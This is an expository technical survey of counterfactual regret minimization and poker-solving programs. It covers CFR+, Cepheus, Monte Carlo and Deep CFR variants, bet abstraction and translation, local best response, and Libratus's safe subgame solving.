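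The second change is to update the players in turn, so that one responds to the strategy the other has just adopted. The third is to give iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average strategy. Over 1,000 iterations, the first 100 then make up 1% of the average instead of 10%. This weighting helps CFR+, but Tammelin and colleagues found it makes ordinary CFR worse. Finally, CFR+ goes through the whole tree in every iteration, whereas many CFR programs sample parts of it.

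Together, the changes greatly reduce the number of iterations needed. In a two-by-two matching game, CFR needed 3,539 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ needed 343. In random games with 1,000 strategies per player, CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

### Dividing the game between 200 machines

Bowling and colleagues split the game tree after the second betting round. The betting can reach that point in 63 ways, and there are 1,755 different flops if those that differ only by a relabelling of suits count as one, which gives 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the part of the game before the split, and 199 others shared the subgames.

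In each iteration, the first machine sent the others the probability of reaching each subgame with each possible private hand. They updated their subgames and returned a counterfactual value for each hand, which the first machine needed for its own update. Each subgame required at most 2,352 probabilities, two for each possible pair of private cards, so the network traffic was only about two gigabytes per iteration.

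The regrets took up far too much space to fit in memory, so each machine compressed its share and stored it on disk. The program first multiplied each regret by a scaling factor and truncated it to a whole number. It then sorted the shared cards and private hands to put similar cases next to each other, predicted each number from earlier ones and stored only the error. This shrank the data by a factor of about 13. Reading from and writing to disk added only about 5% to the running time.

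Rounding too coarsely can stop the strategy from improving. Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, and with four of them CFR+ failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

The full run used 4,800 processor cores and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. It completed 1,579 iterations of about an hour each in 68.5 days, a total of 900 core-years of computation.

### How Bowling and colleagues checked the result

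Cepheus plays the current strategy from the last iteration, although CFR's convergence guarantee covers only the average strategy. Bowling and colleagues computed both and discarded the average because it was more exploitable. Using the current strategy will not work in every game. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) cites a game with three strategies per player in which the current strategy never converges under the CFR+ update rule.

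Bowling and colleagues calculated a best response to Cepheus's final strategy, so their result does not depend on a convergence guarantee. Researchers had long thought this calculation infeasible for a game of this size, until a 2011 method made it much faster. The general convergence bound would have been useless here, because even for the average strategy it allows an error of trillions of big blinds after 1,579 iterations.

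The best responses also put bounds on the value of the game to the dealer. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer, and as the non-dealer it holds any opponent to at most 89.7 mbb/g, so the true value lies between these figures. The gap is about twice the reported exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g because exploitability is averaged over the two positions.

As the dealer, Cepheus almost never makes the final allowed raise before the flop, even with a pair of aces, although some strong players do so with many hands. As the non-dealer, it folds fewer hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies might play differently.

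### What "essentially solved" means

A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy for each side that secures the game's value from the start. Cepheus falls short of this by a tiny amount, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" and justify "essentially" with a thought experiment.

Imagine an opponent who knows the perfect response to Cepheus and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the average result is

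$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00064\text{ big blinds}=0.64\text{ mbb/g}.$$

Over a lifetime of play, there is a one-in-twenty chance that luck moves the result at least 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.05 mbb/g, in Cepheus's favour. A strategy with an exploitability of 1 mbb/g, the threshold Bowling and colleagues set, therefore has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead of its worst possible opponent.

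Cepheus meets this standard, but the standard is weaker than it may sound. An expected loss of 0.986 mbb/g is 1.54 standard deviations, so the perfect opponent would still win 60,000 big blinds on average and finish ahead about 94% of the time. The opponent would also have about a 46% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that Cepheus is beatable. The threshold also assumes that the opponent looks only at chips won and lost. If AIVAT cut the standard deviation to a third, as it has in other tests, the threshold would fall to 0.35 mbb/g and Cepheus would miss it.

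However, no human could work out or remember the perfect response, and a player who falls short of it wins less. The measured exploitability, which does not depend on the length of a lifetime, is the more informative result.

### Discounted and predictive updates

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm introduced discounted CFR, which reduces old regrets gradually. The recommended version, as given by Kim and Sandholm, multiplies positive regret totals by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$ after iteration $t$, halves negative ones, and gives the iteration a weight of $t^2$ in the average strategy. This also reduces the influence of actions that looked good early on, which the floor in CFR+ does not do. In the fold-or-call example, the total for calling is never below −1 after halving, and the player calls 92% of the time by iteration 13. Brown and Sandholm reported that this version consistently outperformed CFR+.

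Predictive CFR+, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, uses the latest regrets as a prediction of the next iteration's. It adds them to the totals a second time when choosing the next strategy, then removes the extra amount. In the example, the totals after iteration 11 are 0.5 for folding and 1 for calling. Counting the latest regret twice raises the total for calling to 2, so the player calls 80% of the time in the next iteration instead of 67%.

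Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) report in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that predictive CFR+ is the fastest method on most benchmarks but does worse than other rules on some poker games. They compared discounted CFR, predictive CFR+ and two new methods on six small games, and no method was best on all six. At high precision, most of the alternatives overtook discounted CFR on Kuhn poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel, Battleship and a three-by-three matrix game. Discounted CFR kept a slight lead on Leduc hold'em when they compared average strategies.

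### Better guarantees and practical speed

Gradient methods with better guarantees than CFR have existed since the early 2000s. For the excessive gap technique and similar methods, the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for CFR. In large games, however, CFR variants have been faster in practice.

Bowling and colleagues note that few entrants in the annual computer poker competition used the excessive gap technique, because it was hard to combine with sampling and did not work with simplified games in which players forget information.

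Another likely reason is the step size. Gradient methods need one to set how far the strategy moves after each iteration, and the right size depends on how large the payoffs are. In CFR, counterfactual values can be thousands of times larger at a common decision than at a rare one, so a single step size is unlikely to suit both. Regret matching avoids the problem because multiplying all the payoffs by a constant doesn't change the probabilities it produces. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with a gradient method that adjusts its own step size at each information set. It performed about as well as predictive CFR+, which suggests that the step size was most of the problem.

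### The worst case for CFR+

Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ converges at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. It is usually much faster, so researchers wondered whether a better guarantee was possible. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, found a small game that suggests not:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-3\\0&3&-4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

They ran the CFR+ update rule on it with alternating updates and weighted averaging. Progress slowed after about 10,000 iterations, and over the last million the error fell as $T^{-0.497}$. The slowest rate anyone had reported before was $T^{-0.74}$. The new rate comes from a line fitted to measurements, which doesn't prove that the error must keep falling so slowly, although later papers treat the question as settled.

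The predictive version was just as slow. When all of a player's regrets are close to zero, a small change in them can completely change the player's strategy. In this game, one player's strategy swings back and forth. This does that player little harm but makes it hard for the other player to learn.

Alternating updates make convergence harder to prove. In the standard proof, the two players' payoffs cancel because both come from the same pairs of strategies. If player 2 responds to a strategy that player 1 has just changed, the pairs no longer match. Farina and colleagues cite a proof that alternation is still safe for the CFR+ rule. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictive CFR+ with alternation still has no general proof of convergence, even for simple matrix games. Yet it is one of the best solvers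 in practice, and the fog-of-war chess program Obscuro uses it.

Several new variants combine practical speed with a guaranteed $1/T$ rate. Zhang and colleagues modified the predictive rule so that the overall size of the regrets never shrinks, which prevents the swings. Their proof requires evaluating the game twice per update. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026) removed that requirement and extended the proof to alternating updates. Nguyen and colleagues used an even simpler fix, adding only half of the latest regret as the prediction. They proved the $1/T$ rate for matrix games, and on 15 larger benchmarks their version usually needed fewer iterations and less time than predictive CFR+.

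For games with several decisions in a row, the proofs by Zhang and colleagues and by Sullins and Kash require an equilibrium in which each player's own choices leave every decision some chance of being reached. No such equilibrium exists if a player must always fold certain hands at the start, because later decisions with those hands are never reached, so the guarantee may not cover full poker games.

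### Automated search for update rules

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) looked for better rules using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best-scoring versions of a program. The search began with CFR+ and scored each candidate by its exploitability on four small games. The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability after 1,000 iterations on 15 of 18 games, including the four training games, and was in the top three on the rest.

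Li and colleagues then removed VAD-CFR's features one at a time. Three mattered most on the 14 games that the search had not used. VAD-CFR leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy, and removing this delay typically made exploitability about 100 times higher. Removing the rapid discounting of negative regrets raised it about 12-fold, and removing the prediction step about 8-fold. WOP-CFR, a simpler algorithm with only these three features, was typically about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the same 14 games, but about six times more exploitable on the training games.

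The search therefore found better rules for small games, but it is less clear how well they would work on a game like limit hold'em. All 18 games are small enough for a program to search exhaustively, and some have three or four players. A 500-iteration delay may also suit a test that stops at 1,000 iterations better than it would suit a longer or shorter run.

### Solving whole games on a graphics processor

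Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as matrix operations, which can also speed up each iteration without changing the update rule. Their version uses one matrix for each level of a player's decision tree. Multiplying by these matrices from top to bottom gives the probability of reaching each decision, and multiplying from bottom to top gives the counterfactual values. A graphics processor can handle a whole level at once, so the number of sequential steps depends mainly on the tree's height, not its total size.

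The speedup over OpenSpiel's C++ version of CFR depended heavily on the size of the game.

| Game | Nodes | Speed relative to C++ version |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 360 times slower |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,400 | 1.9 times slower |
| Tiny Battleship | 59,000 | 6.9 times faster |
| Liar's dice | 290,000 | 1.5 times faster |
| Small Battleship | 2.3 million | 210 times faster |
| Medium Battleship | 15 million | 1,200 times faster |
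| Large Battleship | 52 million | 4,100 times faster |

The maximums in Kim and Sandholm's introduction (3,413 and, for the Python version, 18,889) are lower than those in their results section (about 4,100 and 27,000). They acknowledge that comparing a graphics processor with an ordinary processor is not entirely fair. In the smallest games, the time needed to start each operation on the graphics processor exceeds any time saved.

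Memory still limits the size of game the program can handle, because it has to store numbers for every decision. Limit hold'em has about six billion times as many states as the largest game in the table has nodes. Kim and Sandholm suggest combining their method with the approach used for Cepheus, so that each machine in a cluster could process its own subgames faster.

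## Competition poker programs: shrinking the game and sampling it

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any whole number of dollars up to everything they have left, whereas limit hold'em fixes the bet sizes. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, calculated the size of the two-player version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where each player starts every hand with \$20,000 and the big blind is \$100. The game has $6.31\times10^{164}$ histories and $6.38\times10^{161}$ information sets. Even when hands that differ only by swapping suits are treated as the same, the information sets have $8.27\times10^{160}$ actions in total.

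CFR stores two numbers for each of these actions, usually at eight bytes each, so its tables would need

$$8.27\times10^{160}\times 2\times 8\approx1.3\times10^{162}\text{ bytes}.$$

The tables would need about $10^{82}$ bytes for every atom in the observable universe, which has about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Almost all of this size comes from the choice of bets. Limit hold'em uses the same cards and has only $3.16\times10^{17}$ histories. The 2009 competition game had blinds of \$1 and \$2 and stacks of \$400, also 200 big blinds, and has $1.38\times10^{51}$ histories. Stacks in the later game are the same size relative to the blinds, but players can divide them much more finely. Johanson could count the histories without visiting each one because a player's legal bets depend only on the money left, the bet they face and whether they can check (pass without betting). The program needed about 400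 million counters for these combinations, though the count still took nearly two days.

Competitors therefore solved a much smaller game, called an abstraction, and used its strategy to play the real one. Baby Tartanian8 won the 2016 competition (Brown and Sandholm, 2016, *Baby Tartanian8*). Eric Jackson's Slumbot came second and Tim Reiff's Act1 third. The organisers had at first placed Baby Tartanian8 third in one of the two no-limit events. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explained that a software error had made all the deciding matches use the same sequence of cards, which left an effective sample size of two. New matches gave the corrected order. The margins were small, with Slumbot losing to Baby Tartanian8 by about 12 mbb/g.

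### Merging hands and dropping bets

A player can hold 2.43 billion combinations of private and shared cards on the river, even when hands that differ only by a swap of suits are counted as one. Card abstraction groups these into clusters and uses one strategy for every hand in a cluster. The simplest methods group hands by their average chance of winning. Others also compare how hands might develop. For example, a modest pair and four cards to a flush may win equally often, but the flush draw will become either very strong or nearly worthless, so a good player treats them differently.

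Bet abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions or multiples of the pot. Johanson points out that a program gains little from distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet when each player has \$20,000. Brown and Sandholm chose the bets that smaller versions of their program used most often, and allowed the opponent more bets than their own program. This let the program respond sensibly to unusual bets without using memory to consider making those bets itself.

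Because the two players had different options, Brown and Sandholm had to solve one abstraction for each seat and take one player's strategy from each. Each abstraction had $1.6\times10^{14}$ nodes. Solving both took about 2 million core hours (3,408 processor cores running for 600 hours) on 142 machines with about 18 TB of memory in total. Slumbot needed about 250,000 core hours and 2 TB of memory.

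The finished strategy took up 16 TB, but the competition allowed only 200 GB. Brown and Sandholm made it fit by having the program always play a single action in each situation after the first betting round, so it needed to store only a few bits per situation. They named this version "Baby" because of its reduced size.

### Translating other bets

An opponent in the real game can make bets that the abstraction leaves out, so the program has to translate each one into a bet that the abstraction includes. The simplest approach, hard translation, picks the most similar one.

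Suppose the abstraction includes only a bet equal to the pot and an all-in bet of 20 times the pot, and the opponent bets four times the pot. Hard translation treats this as a pot-sized bet. Calling a pot-sized bet risks one pot to win two, so it breaks even with a hand that wins a third of the time. But the real call risks four pots to win five. With the same hand, the program loses an average of

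$$\tfrac23\times4-\tfrac13\times5=1\text{ pot}.$$

Soft translation chooses at random between the two nearest bets in the abstraction. In 2013 Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a formula for the probabilities, based on how often a player should call. A bluff of $x$ times the pot wins one pot if the opponent folds and loses $x$ pots if they call, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability $1/(1+x)$. (In the cut-down version of Kuhn poker, $x$ is 1/2, which gives the two calls in three found earlier.) If the abstraction has bets of $A$ and $B$ on either side of $x$, the program should treat the bet as $A$ with the probability $f$ that makes its overall calling rate correct:

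$$\frac{f}{1+A}+\frac{1-f}{1+B}=\frac1{1+x},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}.$$

In the example, the program treats the bet as pot-sized 34% of the time and as all-in otherwise, and it calls a fifth of the time overall. That is the right rate, but it still makes some of those calls with hands that are too weak for the real bet.

### Monte Carlo CFR

Even an abstraction can be too large to search completely in every iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) introduced Monte Carlo CFR, which visits a random part of the tree in each iteration. Earlier programs had sampled only the cards, but Monte Carlo CFR can also sample the players' actions.

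If $q(z)$ is the probability of including ending $z$ in the sample, the estimated counterfactual value is

$$\tilde v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\ \sum_{z\text{ in sample}}\frac{1}{q(z)}\,u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)\,\pi^{\sigma}(ha,z).$$

Apart from the factor $1/q(z)$, each term is the same as in ordinary CFR. An ending with a one-in-ten chance of being sampled counts ten times as much when it is, so its average contribution is unchanged. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every ending that could contribute has some chance of being sampled.

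Lanctot and colleagues studied two ways to sample. External sampling updates one player at a time, trying all of that player's actions but sampling a single action for the opponent and a single outcome for each chance event. The sampling probabilities then cancel the opponent and chance probabilities in the formula, so the update doesn't require dividing by small numbers. Outcome sampling plays out one hand, with one action at each decision, and updates only the information sets along the way.

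In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, ordinary CFR gives player 1 a counterfactual regret of 0.125 for betting with the queen. With external sampling, player 1 receives the queen in a third of the samples, and in those the estimated regret ranges from −0.5 to 1.25, depending on player 2's card and sampled actions. These estimates average 0.375, which gives an average of 0.125 over all samples. Outcome sampling gives the same average, but individual estimates range from −2 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1.41 chips, compared with 0.57 for external sampling.

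This noise increases the number of iterations required. With 95% confidence, the regret bound for external sampling is 7.3 times the bound for full CFR, so the same guarantee may take about 54 times as many iterations, regardless of the game's size. The bound for outcome sampling is $1/\delta$ times the bound for external sampling, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant ending, which can be tiny in a long game.

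But each iteration is much faster. If the players make roughly equal numbers of decisions, an iteration of external sampling visits a number of nodes proportional to the square root of the tree's size. In a seven-card version of Goofspiel with 98 million histories, an iteration took 110 seconds with full CFR, 0.15 seconds with external sampling and 0.00015 seconds with outcome sampling. Both sampling methods brought the Nash gap below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, whereas full CFR had to visit 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full CFR in all four games that Lanctot and colleagues tested, but outcome sampling was slower than full CFR in a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves.

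Pruning saves more time by skipping branches that the opponent never enters, or actions whose total regret is so negative that it cannot become positive for many iterations. Baby Tartanian8 used a sampled form of the second method that has no proof of convergence. Brown and Sandholm turned it off for the last five days because it seemed to hurt performance near the end.

### Why a finer abstraction can do worse

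An equilibrium of the abstraction is only guaranteed to be unexploitable by opponents who are limited to the same abstraction. In 2009 Waugh and colleagues found cases in Leduc hold'em where a finer abstraction produced a more exploitable strategy.

In the version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with double stakes for Scissors, a more accurate abstraction can make the program easier to exploit. If the abstraction includes only Rock, the program always plays Rock, and a real opponent can win one point a round with Paper. If Paper is added for both players, the program always plays Paper because it beats Rock, and a real opponent can win two points a round with Scissors.

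This cannot happen if the abstraction limits only the program and leaves the opponent free to use any strategy. The program chooses the strategy with the best worst case, and adding more strategies cannot make that worst case worse. However, the opponent's side of the game is then as large as in the real game.

In 2011, computing exact best responses became practical for limit hold'em, so researchers could directly measure how much a program would lose in the worst case. For the strongest programs from the previous year's competition, this was more than 100 mbb/g. Exact best responses were still far from practical for no-limit hold'em, so researchers could judge those programs only by their match results.

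### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a method that takes little computation to show that a strategy is exploitable. The method, local best response, plays many hands against a program with full access to the program's strategy. It tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It uses the exact cards and bets, without abstraction.

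To choose an action, local best response looks only one move ahead. It assumes that after its own bet the program will either fold immediately or call, with no more betting in the hand. If the pot is $P$, the amount needed to call is $c$, the program folds with probability $f$, and local best response beats the remaining hands with probability $w$, then raising by $b$ is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+b)-(1-w)(c+b)\big].$$

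For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and there is no bet to call. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 40% of the time, and local best response wins 40% of the time when called, the bet is worth $4+0.6\times(8-6)=5.2$ big blinds.

Local best response follows the rules of the game, so on average it cannot win more than an exact best response, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. Lisý and Bowling first tried it on a strategy that always calls, which loses about 50 big blinds a hand in the worst case. Local best response won only 34, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead instead of waiting for more cards. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

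They then tested four competition programs, including two versions of Hyperborean from the University of Alberta, over 100,000 hands per setting. They also tested a program that used no card abstraction but had only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The table gives the winnings of local best response in mbb/g. In settings where local best response could bet, it did so only in the last two rounds.

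| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and in the worst case all four competition programs would lose more than four times as much. Yet these were among the best programs in the world, and less than 24 mbb/g separated the top three of 2016 in their matches. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because it plays one fixed action in most situations. Brown and Sandholm believed it played at the level of an expert professional.

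Most of the loss came from card abstraction. The programs' abstractions almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so these bets usually didn't need translating, yet local best response still won at least 2,597 mbb/g from the programs. Adding bets outside the abstractions made much less difference.

The program without card abstraction had the opposite weakness. It was exploitable for 90 mbb/g by an opponent limited to the program's own four actions, but local best response won 2,403 mbb/g against it when allowed 56 bet sizes. Soft translation reduced this only to 1,981 mbb/g. A low score in the test does not prove that a strategy is safe. When limited to the four actions, local best response lost 536 mbb/g to this program, even though an exact best response would have beaten it.

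Programs did not have enough memory to represent both the cards and the betting in detail, and favouring either left large weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling concluded that no-limit poker needed a substantially different approach. One such approach, used in Libratus, is to solve the rest of the hand during play. Another is to replace manually designed card clusters with neural networks.

### Deep CFR and ESCHER

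*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's two tables with neural networks. In each iteration, the program explores parts of the game with external sampling and saves the sampled regrets in a large buffer. It then trains a network from scratch to predict the regret for each action from the cards and betting. The network can predict similar regrets for similar hands without anyone defining clusters of hands.

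The network learns each action's average regret instead of its total. This doesn't change the resulting strategy, because at any one information set every action's total is divided by the same number, and regret matching uses only the proportions. A second buffer collects the strategies from all the iterations, and at the end another network learns their average.

External sampling needs a simulator that can return to any point in the game and try every action. If a program can only play complete games from the start, it has to use outcome sampling, which is much noisier. A method called DREAM reduces this noise by using learned value estimates as a baseline, much as AIVAT does for match results.

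ESCHER, which McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses learned values more directly. A network estimates the value of each history, including the hidden cards, and the program calculates regrets from these estimates without dividing by sampling probabilities. The player being updated explores with the same strategy in every iteration, so their own contribution to the probability of reaching an information set stays constant. It scales all the regrets there equally, which doesn't change the strategy that regret matching produces. However, the values have to be accurate, which takes a lot of training.

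### Adding discounting and prediction

Deep CFR is based on the original algorithm or a version that gives later iterations more weight. The faster update rules are harder to combine with it because they reset or shrink the running totals after each iteration, and a buffer of old samples doesn't record those changes. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) solved this by training each new network on the previous network's output, with negative values set to zero and the rest discounted, plus the regrets from the latest iteration. One of their two algorithms also trains a network to predict the next regrets.

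They also removed the opponent's probability of reaching the information set from the quantities the network learns. These probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude between common and rare situations, which makes them hard for a network to fit.

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight small games, from Kuhn poker to a six-card version of Goofspiel with 970,000 histories. In most of them, the new algorithms reduced exploitability faster than DREAM or Deep CFR with outcome sampling. The comparison may favour the new algorithms somewhat, because Xu and colleagues searched for the discount settings that gave the lowest final exploitability but took most of the Deep CFR settings from an earlier study.

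The largest game tested was flop hold'em, a limit game that ends after the second betting round and has $4.3\times10^{12}$ histories. Xu and colleagues measured only winnings against five simple programs that follow fixed rules about hand strength. The new algorithms won 11.6 and 11.3 chips a hand, or about 115 mbb/g, while DREAM lost 2.0 chips and Deep CFR lost 7.8. Because the opponents were so simple, these results are weak evidence of how the strategies would do against a best response.

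### Embeddings instead of clusters

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, kept the tables but replaced the clusters. They argue that methods such as Deep CFR are less efficient when the rules are known, because the networks have to learn which hands are similar while also learning how to play.

Their example is a player holding the ace and nine of spades, with the jack and queen of spades and the nine of hearts on the flop. If both nines were tens, the hand would be similar but slightly better, because the king of spades would then complete a straight flush. A program that uses clustering has to either treat the two hands as identical or learn about them separately.

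Embedding CFR instead gives each hand a set of weights over a fixed number of "advisors", each with its own strategy. If a hand has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on advisors that bet 80% and 20% of the time, the program bets it 62% of the time. The program divides the hand's regrets among the advisors in the same proportions, so most of what it learns about one hand also applies to similar hands. The weights come from a network that Fu and colleagues trained beforehand to predict how often each hand wins, draws and loses.

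Embedding CFR was tested on Numeral211 hold'em, a limit game with 40 cards, two private cards per player, two shared cards and three betting rounds. It used 225 advisors in the second round and 396 in the third, a tenth of the number of distinct hands in each. It was compared with three clustering methods, including one used for Libratus, which had as many clusters in each of these rounds as Embedding CFR had advisors. After 1,024 iterations of about a million sampled hands each, Embedding CFR's strategy was clearly less exploitable than the other three, which differed little from one another.

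The comparison held storage and the number of iterations equal but not computing time, which matters because each hand now updates many advisors instead of one cluster. A single run took about 34 days, even for this small game. Fu and colleagues' convergence proof shows that an advisor's regret falls when it acts alone, but it does not cover the case where all the advisors learn together.

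## Libratus: solving the rest of the hand during play

The best no-limit programs of 2016 played a fixed strategy and could lose several big blinds a hand to an opponent who knew it. Libratus recalculates its strategy during the hand, using the exact cards and bets. In January 2017 it became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus's three parts.

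The first part is a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that the program computes before play. To compute it, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction of the game with a sampled form of CFR. The abstraction keeps every hand separate in the first two betting rounds, then groups the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million clusters and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million.

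The second part takes over on the turn, or earlier if no more bets are possible. Libratus then solves the rest of the hand with no card abstraction and a dense set of bet sizes, and solves it again whenever the opponent bets. From this point, it uses the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand is worth. It also raises or lowers all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so opponents have to keep adapting.

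The third part repairs the blueprint overnight. In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounds an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size in the abstraction. After each day of the match, it picked three first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any in the abstraction. It then computed a response to each and added those that had converged by morning. The new responses were approximate equilibrium strategies, which should work against anyone, and Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

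### The match against four professionals

The four professionals, all specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands over 20 days. They shared a prize of \$200,000, most of which depended on their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and finished ahead of each player. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about ±77 mbb/g. This calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

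In test matches against Baby Tartanian8, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g. With subgame solving, Libratus won by 59 ± 28 mbb/g when it used only bets from Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction, and by 63 ± 28 with its full range of bets. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving during play rather than from bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to translate.

In *Libratus* (2017), Brown and Sandholm report a total of about 25 million core hours of computation. Experiments and evaluation took 13 million, the blueprint 6 million, and subgame solving and overnight repairs about 3 million each. By comparison, the run that produced Cepheus took about 8 million core hours. During the match, Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game in progress.

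Brown and Sandholm could measure the exploitability of these methods only in smaller games.

### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

A subgame in poker starts from a public state, the set of all histories consistent with what both players have openly observed. The bets and shared cards are fixed, but the players could hold any pair of private hands. The subgame includes all these histories and every history that can follow them, so it never splits an information set.

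Kubíček and colleagues use a modified version of Matching Pennies that is small enough to work through by hand. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the program then guesses heads, guesses tails or forfeits. It wins a point from the opponent for a correct guess, gets nothing for a wrong one, and loses a point if it forfeits. Forfeiting is a dominated action, since either guess does better whatever the opponent chose. In equilibrium both players pick heads half the time, and the program averages half a point.

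The subgame starts after the opponent has chosen heads or tails. To solve the subgame in isolation, the program needs a probability that the opponent chose heads. If that probability is above a half, the program's best strategy is to guess heads every time, and an opponent who knows this can choose tails so that the program wins nothing. If it is below a half, the program guesses tails every time, and the opponent can choose heads.

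Even the correct probability isn't enough to determine how the program should guess. When it is exactly a half, every mix of guesses earns the same in the subgame, so a solver could return "always guess heads" as a solution. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) make the same point in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, using a version that pays double for matching on tails. The program needs to mix its guesses so that the opponent cannot gain by changing their earlier choice, but that choice is outside the subgame.

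Unsafe subgame solving ignores this problem. It assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far and uses the resulting probabilities for the hidden information. Suppose that in the blueprint the opponent chooses heads 51% of the time and the program guesses each side half the time. The program's strategy is already optimal, but unsafe solving replaces it with always guessing heads, which raises the program's exploitability from zero to half a point.

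Unsafe solving nevertheless often works well in poker, and it needs less information from the blueprint. Libratus uses it once, when it first reaches the turn, and uses safer methods after that.

### The resolving gadget

In 2014 Burch, Johanson and Bowling found a way to solve a subgame without assuming how the opponent had played so far. They turned the subgame into a gadget game, which starts by letting the opponent choose, for each private hand, whether to enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff and stop. The payoff is what the opponent would earn with that hand by playing a best response to the program's blueprint.

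The gadget game begins with a chance move that selects a starting position. Each position's probability depends on the cards and the program's own earlier play, but not on the opponent's choices, as in the calculation of counterfactual values. After solving the game, the program keeps its own strategy and discards the opponent's.

Suppose the blueprint in Matching Pennies forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time. On average, an opponent who chose heads breaks even, and one who chose tails wins half a point. In the gadget game, the opponent therefore gets 0 for stopping with heads and 0.5 for stopping with tails. Any strategy for the program that makes entering no better than stopping is a solution. Guessing each side half the time works, because the opponent would then lose half a point on average by entering with either side.

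### Why the new strategy is no more exploitable

The opponent can guarantee the fixed payoff with every hand by never entering the subgame. The program can keep the opponent from getting more with any hand by playing the blueprint inside the subgame. The value of the gadget game to the opponent is therefore the average of the fixed payoffs. If the opponent could get more than the fixed payoff by entering with even one hand, it could enter with only that hand and beat this average. The program's equilibrium strategy prevents that, so the opponent cannot gain by entering with any hand.

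The program then plays the new strategy in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. At any earlier point, the value of the opponent's best response depends on the values of the positions that follow. It is an average of them at chance events and the program's moves, and the highest of them at the opponent's own decisions. Since no hand's value at the start of the subgame has risen, the value at the start of the whole game cannot have risen either:

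$$\mathcal{E}(\text{blueprint with new subgame strategy})\le\mathcal{E}(\text{blueprint}).$$

Exploitability falls if the best response to the new strategy sometimes enters the subgame with a hand whose value has dropped. The guarantee also holds if the program solves many subgames separately as it reaches them, because each solution leaves the opponent's values no higher than before.

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. The fixed payoffs must be the true best-response values, and the solver must find an equilibrium of the gadget game. In practice, both the payoffs and the equilibrium are approximate.

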